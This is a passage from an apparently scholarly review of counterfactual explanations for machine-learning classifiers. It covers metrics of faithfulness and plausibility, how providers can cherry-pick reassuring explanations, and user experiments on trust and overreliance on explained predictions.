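ECCCo has a built-in advantage on faithfulness. Its energy penalty moves counterfactuals towards records with a high score for the target class, and the nearly noiseless sampling produces comparison records that also tend to score highly. When Altmeyer and colleagues removed the energy penalty on California Housing, unfaithfulness for the ordinary ensemble rose from 3.69 to 4.03, almost the same as for Wachter and colleagues' method. Removing the uncertainty penalty raised it only to 3.70. A high faithfulness score therefore shows mainly that the search lowered the energy as intended.

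The implausibility scores avoid this circularity because they use real records, but they may exaggerate the gap between the ensembles. Altmeyer and colleagues used the same penalty weights for every model on a given data set. Joint-energy training includes a term that keeps energies small, and ordinary training does not, so the same weight may push the search much further on an ordinary network. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that ECCCo sometimes overshoots. On California Housing, the average total change to a record was 4.76 for the ordinary ensemble and 2.27 for the joint-energy ensemble. Some of the implausibility may therefore come from the strength of the penalty. Repeating the comparison with weights tuned to each model would show how much.

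Changes this large also make ECCCo a poor source of advice. Wachter and colleagues' method reversed the ordinary ensemble's predictions with a total change of only 1.04.

Average distance to the real records in a class is also an imperfect measure of realism. It is lowest near the middle of the class, so an average record can score better than most real ones. Altmeyer and colleagues chose it over distance to the nearest real record because that record might be an outlier.

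Such scores can differ widely from what people see in the images. For a simple network on MNIST, ECCCo has an unfaithfulness of 0.243 and REVISE 0.248. The scores vary so little between runs that even this gap is statistically detectable, but it is far too small to tell us much about the pictures. REVISE also has slightly lower implausibility than ECCCo+, at 0.301 against 0.306, but Altmeyer and colleagues found that ECCCo+ did much better when they looked at the pictures.

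The faithfulness score also requires the network's gradients, which describe how its output responds to small changes in the input. Decision trees have no gradients, so the score does not apply to them. An outside auditor who can only submit records and see the decisions cannot compute the score directly. The experiments show that realistic explanations can look alike for different models, but they had no human participants, so they do not show that this changes anyone's trust.

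### Approved regions without any data

Earlier, in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) warned that a counterfactual may be valid only because of an accident of training. To illustrate this, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the half-moons data. Their forest had only three trees but classified 98 per cent of the test records correctly. Near one of the records they examined, the forest predicted the other class in a small region that contained no training records of that class. A search for a nearby counterfactual could end in that region.

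A counterfactual is *justified* if a continuous path that crosses no decision boundary connects it to a training record that the model correctly assigns to the same class. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region with no such record. In lending, this would be a region where the model approves applicants but the training data contains none who repaid.

A computer cannot check every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues approximate it with a chain of closely spaced points. To examine the surroundings of a record, they proceed as follows:

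1. Find the nearest training record that the model correctly assigns to the other class, and draw a sphere around the original record that just reaches it.
2. Scatter many random points inside the sphere, and keep those that the model assigns to the other class.
3. Group the points that chains of short steps connect. Any group linked to the training record from step 1 is justified.
4. Widen the search to the next nearest training record of that class, and continue until each remaining group either connects to one or stops growing. Groups that never connect are unjustified.

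They then tested three existing counterfactual methods on the riskiest records, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The models in the table are random forests with 200 trees, except in one row.

| Data set | Records with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Justified results from the three methods, riskiest records only |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | 41% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons | 37% | 67–83% |
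| Boston Housing | 63% | 84–100% |
| Boston Housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 93–100% |
| Recidivism | 81% | 94–98% |

Laugel and colleagues emphasise the cases where the methods gave unjustified counterfactuals, but the cases where they gave justified ones may matter just as much for judging a model. In the recidivism data, four out of five defendants had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, and for these defendants they made up an average of 27 per cent of nearby counterfactuals. Yet even for the riskiest records, the methods nearly always returned a justified one. That helps a defendant who wants a well-founded explanation, but someone who reads only these explanations would not learn that the model also has unjustified counterfactuals.

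A model's prediction in a pocket may be right. Nobody knows, because the pocket contains no data, and Laugel and colleagues accept that a classifier has to generalise beyond its training data. They give no test accuracies for the models in the table, so their results do not show whether more accurate models have fewer pockets.

The test by Laugel and colleagues can expose one kind of defect, pockets, but a model without pockets can still be bad. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, never produces unjustified counterfactuals, and neither does a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training record. The bank's flawed model F would also pass. If the number of phones can vary continuously, a straight path from an application with an income of 30 and two phone numbers to an approved applicant with an income of 45 and one number stays within the region F approves. According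 to Laugel and colleagues, ongoing experiments even suggested that adversarial examples meet their definition of justified.

### Do strange counterfactuals prove a bad model?

Neither realistic nor unrealistic counterfactuals show whether a model is good or bad. A classifier like the bank's model G can apply a sound rule without having learned what applicants look like, and unrealistic counterfactuals can arise even when a model has learned this perfectly.

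The blog post *Why Better Models Can Create Stranger Counterfactuals* argues that a model that has learned two clearly separated groups leaves little room for a plausible counterfactual between them. The post is based on *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* by Liao, Yoo and colleagues (2026). The paper's classifier describes each class with bell curves and accounts for how features depend on one another, so the search for a counterfactual does not, for example, raise someone's education without considering their age. The paper makes the point about separated groups only in a remark in its conclusion, because its experiments measure running time and robustness, not plausibility.

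The remark is nevertheless easy to verify with a single feature. Suppose that there are equally many creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, that each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the classifier has learned both curves exactly. The nearest counterfactual for a typical rejected applicant lies on the decision boundary, halfway between the centres of the two groups:

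| Distance between the centres | Classifier's accuracy | Density of creditworthy applicants at the boundary, relative to their centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 61% |
| 4 | 98% | 14% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 1% |

The classifier in every row is as accurate as possible, but the counterfactual becomes stranger as accuracy rises. This happens because the groups are well separated and the counterfactual must stay close to the original input.

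A worse classifier can even give more plausible counterfactuals. In the last row, moving the boundary to the centre of the creditworthy group would make the classifier reject half of all creditworthy applicants. The nearest counterfactual would then be a typical creditworthy applicant, even without a surrogate or a plausibility filter.

A search can avoid the sparse region between the groups by continuing past the boundary, but the person must then make a larger change. Liao and colleagues require the decision to hold when a person carries out the advice imprecisely, but they allow for deviations of only 0.01 or 0.05 on a scale adjusted for the spread of the data, which barely moves the counterfactual off the boundary. Altmeyer and colleagues expected records near the boundary to be implausible, so they let every search run until further steps made almost no difference. The strange counterfactuals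 that ECCCo found for ordinary networks are therefore unlikely to come from stopping too early.

The search method can also cause flaws in an explanation. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues applied five methods to nine image classifiers and tried every possible target class. One method, which steers the search towards a typical example of the target class, in one case left a checkerboard pattern in the corner of a digit image where other methods left none.

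They also found that measures of plausibility often disagree. On digits, the method that steers towards a typical example did best on a measure based on how well networks trained on individual classes can reconstruct the picture, but worst on a related measure and on Moran's I, a statistic for how similar neighbouring pixels are. Whether a counterfactual counts as plausible can therefore depend on the researcher's choice of measure.

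Failed searches make models even harder to compare. For digit classifiers with accuracies of 95 to 99 per cent, four of the methods found counterfactuals for only 27 to 69 per cent of the combinations of image and target class. For classifiers of colour photographs, with accuracies of 58 to 84 per cent, the same four methods succeeded in 75 to 99 per cent. One would expect this difference if counterfactuals are harder to find when classes are well separated. But the data sets also differ in other ways, and Kareem and colleagues attribute failures to time limits, restricted searches and faulty software.

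If a method fails on the hardest cases for one model but not for another, the averages over its successes cover different sets of cases for the two models. The REVISE scores of Altmeyer and colleagues have this weakness. A fairer comparison would use the same records and target classes for both models, report every failure, and average only over the cases where the method succeeded for both.

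## Choosing among explanations to reassure the reader

In the experiments that compared strong and weak models, the weak ones looked good as an unintended effect of the search. A bank that wants to hide a flaw can also choose which counterfactual to show, because most applicants have many valid ones.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers who debug their own model want the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused a loan may not want to give one, because the applicant could use it to challenge the decision. On the German Credit data, which describe each person by 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual. A lender can choose among these, and its choice of model gives it further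 options. In a test on one typical individual, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision.

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, see three main motives for exploiting this freedom: avoiding liability, promoting a belief and making money. For example, a bank that favours one demographic group could hide this from a rejected applicant by telling her only to double her income. The trust that explanations create is also valuable in itself. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) cites user studies in which merely adding explanations increased people's trust and made decisions seem fairer to them. As *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) points out, the person who explains may want to create trust while the person who asks wants to understand.

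### How much the methods disagree

A provider can get different explanations by switching methods. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023) measured how much these explanations differ. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 tabular data sets and explained 200 predictions per model with ten counterfactual methods. They also used SHAP, which scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and Anchors, which gives if-then rules. The twelve methods produced 192,000 explanations in total.

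In one of their examples, a model predicts that a 26-year-old woman earns less than $50,000 a year. One method found no counterfactual for her. Of the other nine methods, two changed her sex to male, four changed her race and three changed neither. The shortest explanation changed only her capital gains.

Across all the data sets, the share of features in one method's explanation that were missing from another's averaged between 23 and 74 per cent, depending on the methods. Brughmans and colleagues then calculated what share of the features a provider could keep out of an explanation by choosing a suitable method, and what share the provider could bring in:

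| Methods available | Can keep out, random forest | Can keep out, neural network | Can bring in, random forest | Can bring in, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten counterfactual methods | 99.6% | 99.6% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| The six that aim for plausibility | 98.6% | 98.4% | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| The four that do not | 97.0% | 97.8% | 37.4% | 35.6% |
| All ten, plus SHAP and Anchors | 99.9% | 99.8% | 73.9% | 72.8% |

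Requiring plausibility does little to limit this choice. Even using only the six methods that aim for it, a provider could leave almost any feature out of the explanation. These methods also make it easier to include a particular feature, because they tend to change more features at once.

The figures for keeping features out are less alarming than they sound. Sparse explanations leave out most features anyway, and the count includes features that the model may hardly use. The count also treats each feature separately, so it does not show that a provider could leave out race and everything correlated with it together.

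A feature that appears in an explanation may also be irrelevant to the decision. One of the methods that changed the woman's race used a real person's record as its explanation, and that person differed from her in several ways, including higher capital gains. The shortest explanation made the same change to her capital gains without changing her race, so the change of race was unnecessary. Brughmans and colleagues stress that disagreement does not make any explanation wrong, since each reverses the prediction.

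### What counts as cherry-picking

Choosing is unavoidable when there are many counterfactuals, so an accusation of cherry-picking needs a standard to measure the choice against. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, start from the set of explanations that the provider's procedure can produce for a record x:

> E(x) = { A_f(x) : f in F, A in M }

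Each explanation method gives an explanation for each model the provider considers. A utility function ranks these explanations, for example by how close they are to the original record, and a fixed rule breaks ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first.

The definition assumes that the provider fixed the procedure before seeing the results. One of their examples shows why this matters. A 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 has been refused a loan. Two of her five counterfactuals are:

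| Counterfactual | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

Of the five candidates, the first ranks best if the criterion is fewest changes, and the second if it is smallest distance. If the bank had already committed to the fewest changes, showing her the second would be cherry-picking. But if it states its criterion only after seeing the candidates, it can present the second as the correct result of a respectable procedure. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of selective disclosure "omittance".

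### What an auditor can detect

An auditor with full access to the model, the code, the random seeds and the stated criterion can rerun the procedure. Hinns and colleagues tried this on census data with a fictional provider who wanted to avoid explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. Checking the first ten records was enough to refute his claim that he chose the closest counterfactual. It was not enough when he claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, because his explanations for those records tied with the best available. Among the first 100 records, however, eight had a better explanation than the one he gave.

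Even a perfect match would show only that the stated procedure can produce these explanations. The provider may still have tried other procedures and not disclosed them.

An auditor with partial access may have the code but not the random seeds. Many counterfactual methods involve chance, so even honest runs differ from one another. Hinns and colleagues tested whether selection can be distinguished from this variation. They used a version of DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, that randomly swaps in values from other records and stops at the first valid counterfactual. They ran it 200 times on the same 500 records, letting it change any feature in 100 runs and only non-sensitive features in the other 100.

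Restricting the features usually increased the number of changes needed. But when Hinns and colleagues paired restricted and unrestricted runs with the same seeds, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average in 25 of the 100 pairs. An auditor who sees only one run can't make this comparison. Measures of proximity and plausibility were similarly sensitive to the seeds, and switching between versions of DiCE made more difference than rerunning the same one.

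This result comes from a single data set and a method that relies heavily on chance. A method that always found the best counterfactual would give the provider less freedom to choose reassuring explanations. The comparison also used only explanation-quality scores. An auditor who counted how often each feature appeared in the explanations would soon notice that sex never did, although the provider could reply that nobody should advise people to change their sex.

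An auditor who has only the explanations, such as a group of rejected applicants comparing their letters, is in the weakest position. Hinns and colleagues prove that, without any limits on the possible models, methods and criteria, such an auditor cannot establish whether an explanation was cherry-picked. Knowing that the model is simple can help. Suppose a bank says that its model adds up weighted features, but the letters imply that a high income helps men and hurts women. Such a model would treat a high income the same way for everyone, so something the bank has said must be false.

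Bordt and colleagues conclude that an auditor who can submit records to the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly.

### Perfect fidelity and misplaced trust

None of these experiments involved people reading the explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, studied whether selected explanations can change readers' trust. Their explanations were sets of if-then rules that summarise a whole model, not counterfactuals. They measured fidelity as the share of records on which the rules and the model agree.

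They first proved that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. Suppose x₁ is a feature that people think a model should use, and x₂ is one that they think it must not use. The model B and the explanation E are:

> B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0
>
> E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

If a forbidden feature and an acceptable one are always equal in the data, an explanation that uses only the acceptable feature can agree on every record with a model that uses only the forbidden one. The explanation then has perfect fidelity but omits the feature the model uses. A second theorem extends this result to cases where the other features predict the forbidden one well but not perfectly, as postcodes may predict race.

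The theorem assumes that people decide whether to trust a model by checking which features its explanation mentions. To test this, Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who were familiar with bail decisions. The students looked at 37 features of defendants and marked those that a model should or should not use. They objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

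The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two wanted features. It was right about 83 per cent of defendants in the test data. They also prepared three explanations of it, with fidelities between 97 and 99 per cent. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
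|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and both wanted features | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 70% |
| Explanation with both wanted features, but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so one different answer would change a percentage by about ten points. Even so, the gap between the first two rows and the last two is far too wide to be due to chance. The students' reasons also centred on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those whose explanation left out race and gender still trusted the model.

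The other six students could explore several explanations interactively, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. This is encouraging, but six people are too few to show that interactivity solves the problem.

### What carries over to counterfactuals

The theorem does not apply directly to counterfactuals, because a counterfactual has to change the model's output. The rule "x₁ ≥ 0" names a feature that the model ignores, so raising x₁ alone would not change the output. A valid counterfactual therefore cannot attribute the output entirely to an irrelevant feature, but it can omit a relevant one, as "income 40" omitted the phone numbers that the bank's model F also used.

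The students' reactions are more likely to carry over to counterfactuals, because an applicant or loan officer can also see which features a counterfactual mentions. But the study did not test this. The students were invited to treat the rules as a description of the whole model, while a counterfactual concerns one person and readers may not treat it that way. The students also only stated their trust and never had to act on a prediction.

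In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) had 350 people judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with predictions from a model that was biased against women. One version of the model used gender directly, while the other used the applicant's university, which revealed gender if it was a women's college. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

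The charts helped people notice the unfairness when they showed gender, but not when they showed university. But in both versions, people who saw the charts accepted fewer women than people who saw only the predictions. Even those who could see the bias did not correct for it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalise the model's decisions.

How an explanation is presented can also affect trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared five explanation tools on biased models. The better people understood a model, the less they trusted it, largely because they noticed its bias. When the researchers changed the design so that people perceived less bias, trust rose even though comprehension stayed high. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested the effect of adding components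 to explanations that were correct but didn't help people judge a model's accuracy or fairness. These additions led to unjustified support for highly discriminatory models.

### Selection without intent

Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, distinguish dark patterns, which are deliberate tricks, from harmful effects that nobody intended. They found an unintended effect in their own research, where participants watched robots that behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One robot showed only its numerical estimates of how good each action was, without labels. Participants with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in the numbers. Those with a background rated this robot as more intelligent even though they found it the hardest to understand.

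With counterfactuals, a default setting can have the same effect as deliberate selection. Goethals and colleagues note that some methods, including DiCE, let the user list the features that may change. If sensitive features are not on the list, no explanation will reveal discrimination. A provider might leave them off to hide bias, or because explanations must be actionable, which rules out advice to change one's sex or race. Under Hinns and colleagues' definition, a bank that declares in advance that it will leave these features off, and always does so, isn't cherry-picking.

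Practitioners can also choose explanations out of habit. In a survey that Brughmans and colleagues cite, 84 per cent of practitioners said that they regularly encountered explanations that disagreed. They had no principled way to choose, so they used the method they knew best. Some providers may have good motives for being selective. Goethals and colleagues mention those who avoid explanations that would reinforce stereotypes, but doubt that a provider should make that decision alone.

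The applicant learns the same thing whether or not the bank meant to deceive her, though intent matters for deciding whom to blame. If the model refused her because she is a woman, but the method is not allowed to change the applicant's sex in its counterfactuals, the explanation will cite her income instead.

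## Experiments on how far people rely on explained predictions

The law students who trusted a biased bail model only had to say whether they would deploy it. To show overreliance, an experiment has to record what people do when a model gives them a wrong prediction. It also needs a group that sees the same predictions without explanations, because people follow many wrong predictions even when they get no explanation.

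### What a study has to measure

The effect of explanations on overreliance is the difference

> P(accept | wrong prediction, explained) − P(accept | wrong prediction, not explained)

It also matters how much explanations change people's acceptance of correct predictions. Suppose that explanations raise acceptance of wrong predictions from 40 to 60 per cent, and of correct ones from 70 to 90 per cent. The explanations have made the model more persuasive without helping people tell its correct predictions from its wrong ones. A researcher who reports only the overall acceptance rate would miss this.

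Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, cite a finding that only 7 per cent of papers proposing counterfactual methods include a user evaluation. In the earlier studies they review, counterfactuals sometimes raised trust and sometimes had no effect on it. Researchers typically measured trust by questionnaire.

### Explaining advice that is worthless

To detect unwarranted reliance, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, gave people advice from SAL3, an invented system that they presented as machine learning but that guessed at random. The 162 participants each judged eight cases, for example whether someone had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day or whether water was safe to drink. They gave their own answer, saw SAL3's, and then kept or changed theirs. The researchers picked cases so that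 SAL3 was right exactly half the time.

One group also saw explanations, which an algorithm produced by looking up similar past cases. If at least 60 per cent of those cases agreed with SAL3's guess, participants read the percentage. Otherwise they read a list of features in which the case differed from the most similar past cases, and a counterfactual claim that SAL3 would have predicted the opposite if those features had been different. Participants therefore got a counterfactual precisely when the data gave the guess little support.

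Among participants who initially disagreed with SAL3, explanations roughly doubled the odds of switching to its answer (odds ratio 2.18, p = 0.039, where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if explanations had no effect). Someone who would otherwise switch 40 per cent of the time would switch about 59 per cent of the time with explanations, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 75 per cent. People who saw explanations also gave SAL3 higher trust ratings.

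SAL3's record could not justify this extra reliance. But Sadeghi and colleagues do not report separately how often people switched to wrong answers, and they pool the counterfactuals with the other explanations. Their counterfactuals were also invalid. SAL3's answers did not depend on any feature, so changing one would not have changed the answer. The experiment therefore shows that convincing text can increase reliance, but not whether valid counterfactuals have the same effect.

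*Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023) describes a similar test with 380 people, who estimated what they could charge for subletting six apartments. A supposed AI then recommended a price 10 to 20 per cent above or below each person's own estimate, at random. The researchers measured reliance as

> weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate)

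A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. The group averages were:

| Recommendation | No explanation | Feature importance | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the price | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Lower the price | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Someone who first said $1,000 and got a recommendation of $830 would on average have ended at about $883 without an explanation and $867 with a counterfactual. The effect of counterfactuals was statistically significant for recommendations to lower the price (p = 0.02), but not when recommendations to lower and raise it were combined (p = 0.19). The researchers' hypotheses about explanations had not distinguished between the two kinds of recommendation. The researchers suggest that people resisted raising the price, whatever the explanation, because they feared finding no tenant. The researchers excluded more than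 half of the 798 people who finished the survey, mostly for failing attention and memory checks.

No apartment had a true price, so nobody could strictly follow a wrong recommendation. But the experiment shows why experiments need a group that gets no explanations. People in that group moved more than two thirds of the way towards a random number. Without that group, researchers might have attributed the shift to the explanations.

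### Explaining a flawed rule

Critics of counterfactuals worry more about models that are wrong in ways that sound reasonable than about models that guess at random. An experiment in the Netherlands came closer to testing this concern. Its 45 participants, none of them diabetic, decided whether an imaginary patient with type 1 diabetes needed more or less insulin than usual. A fictitious system advised them using rules that were partly wrong. For example, the correct rule was to raise the dose when the temperature was above 26 °C, but the system did so only above 31 °C.

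One group saw only the advice. Another also saw the rule that separated the two possible recommendations, which is much like a counterfactual, and a third saw examples. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves instead of generating them with a counterfactual method. Everyone practised with feedback on 18 cases, and the advice was wrong in six of them. They then decided 30 more cases, in which the advice was again right two thirds of the time.

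Participants who saw examples or rules as explanations followed the advice more often than those who saw no explanation. The evidence is strong for examples (p < 0.001) but weak for rules (p = 0.049). The result for rules excludes one participant who followed the advice only a third of the time, and this exclusion affected the analysis.

The researchers concluded that explanations lead people to follow advice more often even when it is wrong. They had counted all the advice people followed, right and wrong together, but the separate effect can be worked out because there were only two possible answers. A participant decided correctly by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. With advice that is right two thirds of the time, it follows that, in percentage points,

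> change in wrong advice followed = 1.5 × (change in all advice followed − change in correct decisions)

In the experiment, explanations clearly increased how often people followed the advice, but correct decisions rose only slightly and not significantly. If explanations raised the share of advice followed by 15 percentage points and the share of correct decisions by 3, people would have followed wrong advice 18 points more often. The researchers' conclusion is therefore probably right, though each group had only about 15 people. Participants' own sense of whether they could spot bad advice did not correlate significantly with how many correct decisions they made.

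### More reliance on a fairly good model

More reliance is not a bad thing if the model is better than its users. In Röber and colleagues' experiment, 236 people estimated Dutch house prices with help from a model that accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in prices on test data. The abstract calls the design within-subjects, which would mean that everyone saw every type of explanation. In fact, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

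- no explanation
- scores for the importance of each feature
- a single-point counterfactual, with one new value for each changed feature
- an interval counterfactual, with a range of values for each feature

The counterfactuals described a house that the model would value at 50,000 less. In the first 20 trials, participants saw the model's prediction, along with an explanation if their group received one, and estimated the true price. The interval group estimated it more accurately than the group without explanations. In the next 20, participants guessed what the model would predict, and no group did significantly better than another. In the last 30, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the model do it. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations (p < 0.01), but only when participants could see all ten features of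 the house. Single-point counterfactuals had no significant effect on any of these measures.

Interval counterfactuals thus made people more willing to leave the decision to the model without making them better at predicting what it would do. Critics fear this pattern, but it is not evidence of overreliance here, because participants' own estimates tended to be further from the truth than the model's, so leaving the decision to it was often sensible. Participants also made this choice before seeing a prediction, so they could not reject a particular bad one. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment would have to vary the model's accuracy to show whether the trust was warranted.

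They also claim in their abstract that intervals are superior to the other explanations, but in their discussion they report no significant differences between types of explanation. In the first block, the estimated effect was −0.164 for intervals and −0.123 for single points, where a negative number means a smaller error. The effect for intervals was significant and the effect for single points narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), which is a poor reason to think that intervals work and single points don't.

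Other researchers have measured trust but not reliance. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) explained a model's confidence rather than its predictions. In one example, the model predicted with 57.8 per cent confidence that a service worker earned less than $50,000. If the person had been a manager, the model would have made the same prediction with only 30.1 per cent confidence.

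One experiment had 180 participants, half of whom worked with predictions of income and half with predictions of which employees would leave a company. They had to pick which of three people the model would be most confident about. Those who saw counterfactuals, in a table or a graph, did better at this and gave the model higher trust ratings than those who saw none. But participants never had to decide whether to accept a prediction, and their trust ratings could have risen just as much for a model that was usually wrong.

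*Show Me How* (2025), which combined counterfactuals with a language-model chatbot, suggests that novices tend to over-rely on such explanations. The study inferred this from how novices used the chatbot and how little they knew about its likely faults, rather than measuring overreliance directly. Users who knew more about these faults were more cautious.

### Experiments in which people became more sceptical

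The experiment that comes closest to measuring overreliance on predictions explained by counterfactuals found the opposite effect. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) asked 559 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely defendants were to commit another crime before trial. Each person rated 30 defendants. One group had no help, one saw a model's risk score, and four saw the score with an explanation.

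Two of these four groups saw counterfactuals from DiCE. The "diverse" version could change any of the six features the model used. The "selective" version could change only age, number of earlier convictions and the severity of the charge. The researchers computed a gain for each group, on a scale where 0 is the performance of people without help and 1 is the performance of the model alone:

| What people saw | Gain |
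|---|---|
| Score only | 0.56 |
| Score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.45 |
| Score and selective counterfactuals | 0.38 |
| Score and the contributions of all features | 0.54 |
| Score and the contributions of the top features | 0.47 |

People did no better with any of the explanations than with the score alone. When Ibrahim and colleagues looked only at defendants whom the model had misjudged, people who saw diverse counterfactuals did significantly better than people who saw only the score. No other explanation had this effect. The group that saw diverse counterfactuals was also the only one whose opinion of the model's accuracy matched the accuracy they had experienced.

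This result may be a fluke. With four types of explanation and a threshold of p < 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly one in five. If the effect is real, people shown diverse counterfactuals probably did worse on the defendants whom the model had judged correctly, because their overall gain was no higher than with the score alone. The explanations would then have made them more sceptical of the model in general, not better at spotting its mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues take the result as a sign that some explanations could "disguise inaccurate and unfair AI predictions", although it suggests the opposite.

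The participants' comments suggest a reason for their scepticism. One participant began to ignore the counterfactuals because they involved "really high numbers of other convictions or weird crimes". DiCE had generated them at random, with few limits on how strange they could be. The selective version changed only features that an established risk formula treats as important, though participants criticised it for putting too much emphasis on age. People who saw this version did no better on the model's mistakes. Perhaps strange counterfactuals make people doubt a model, and more sensible ones remove a useful warning. But the study was not designed to test this and did not directly compare the two versions on the model's mistakes.

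Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, also found that counterfactuals made people more sceptical. Seven therapists and ten students watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth and graded the movement. In one condition, they saw a model's grade and a chart of its three most important features. In the other, they also saw counterfactuals, such as how much smaller certain shoulder and elbow movements would have had to be for the grade to fall from 2 to 0. Everyone did eight assessments in each condition, and the researchers picked cases so that the model was wrong in five of them.

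According to the abstract, counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21 per cent. That figure is actually the increase in right decisions, 29 out of 136. The detailed counts, set against the number of wrong and right grades that people saw, are more informative:

| Change when counterfactuals were added | Wrong grades accepted | Right grades accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 fewer, out of 35 | 6 fewer, out of 21 |
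| Students | 28 fewer, out of 50 | 4 fewer, out of 30 |

Across both groups, acceptance fell by 46 percentage points for wrong grades but also by 20 points for right ones, so whether counterfactuals help depends on how often the model is right. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right more than about 70 per cent of the time, counterfactuals would reduce the number of right decisions. The model did much better on its full data set than on the cases the researchers had picked, so counterfactuals might well do harm in normal use.

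The effect may also be smaller than these counts suggest. Lee and Chew compared each person's grades before and after they saw the model's output. When the output was wrong, the students' score for correct grading fell by 18.0 points with the chart alone and by 14.0 with counterfactuals added. The therapists' score fell by 8.6 and 2.8 points, respectively. These differences are modest, and even with counterfactuals, both groups graded worse after seeing a wrong output than they had alone. No group saw the model's grades without an explanation, so the study cannot show whether counterfactuals reduced overreliance or only offset an increase caused by the chart.

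Participants rated their trust in the model at 74 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45 with counterfactuals added. Lee and Chew consider the lower rating more appropriate, since the model was right in only three of eight cases. But participants also found the version with counterfactuals less useful, more tiring and more frustrating, so they may have trusted the model less because they disliked using that version.

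### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things:

| Task | People | Group without explanations | Separate results for wrong predictions | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, rain and water | 162 | yes | no | switching to the system's answer, trust ratings |
| Apartment prices | 380 | yes | no | movement towards the advice, trust ratings |
| Insulin doses | 45 | yes | no | advice followed, correct decisions |
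| House prices | 236 | yes | no | choosing the model over oneself |
| Income and staff departures | 180 | yes | no | trust ratings |
| Reoffending | 559 | yes | yes | quality of people's risk estimates |
| Movement after a stroke | 17 | no | yes | accepting or rejecting grades, trust ratings |

Only the reoffending experiment included a group without explanations and also reported results for wrong predictions separately. So the other studies cannot directly contradict its finding about wrong predictions, even where they found that explanations increased reliance.

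Trust ratings and behaviour can also diverge. In the apartment experiment, counterfactuals sometimes changed people's price estimates but hardly affected their trust ratings, so the researchers would have found no effect if they had used only a questionnaire.

Sadeghi and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement in the literature to differences in how easily people can check an answer. People who can see whether a prediction is right judge the model by its performance and have little need for an explanation, while a convincing explanation has more influence on people who can't. Some of the results above fit this idea. Therapists, who know what a healthy movement looks like, were misled less by wrong grades than students were. With SAL3, people who had no confidence in their first answer switched in 71 per cent of cases without an explanation and 87 per cent with one, compared with 10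 and 14 per cent for the most confident people.

However, Sadeghi and colleagues had expected the effect of SAL3's explanations to depend on people's confidence, and they found no significant dependence. The idea also cannot explain why explanations increased reliance in the SAL3 experiment but not in the reoffending one, because both tasks are hard to check. For hard tasks where explanations had no effect, Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that participants may have been too uncertain to bother with them, or that researchers used the wrong measure of trust. If these exceptions are allowed, the idea fits almost any result. A proper test would use the same explanations with an easy task and a hard one, but their experiment included only hard tasks.

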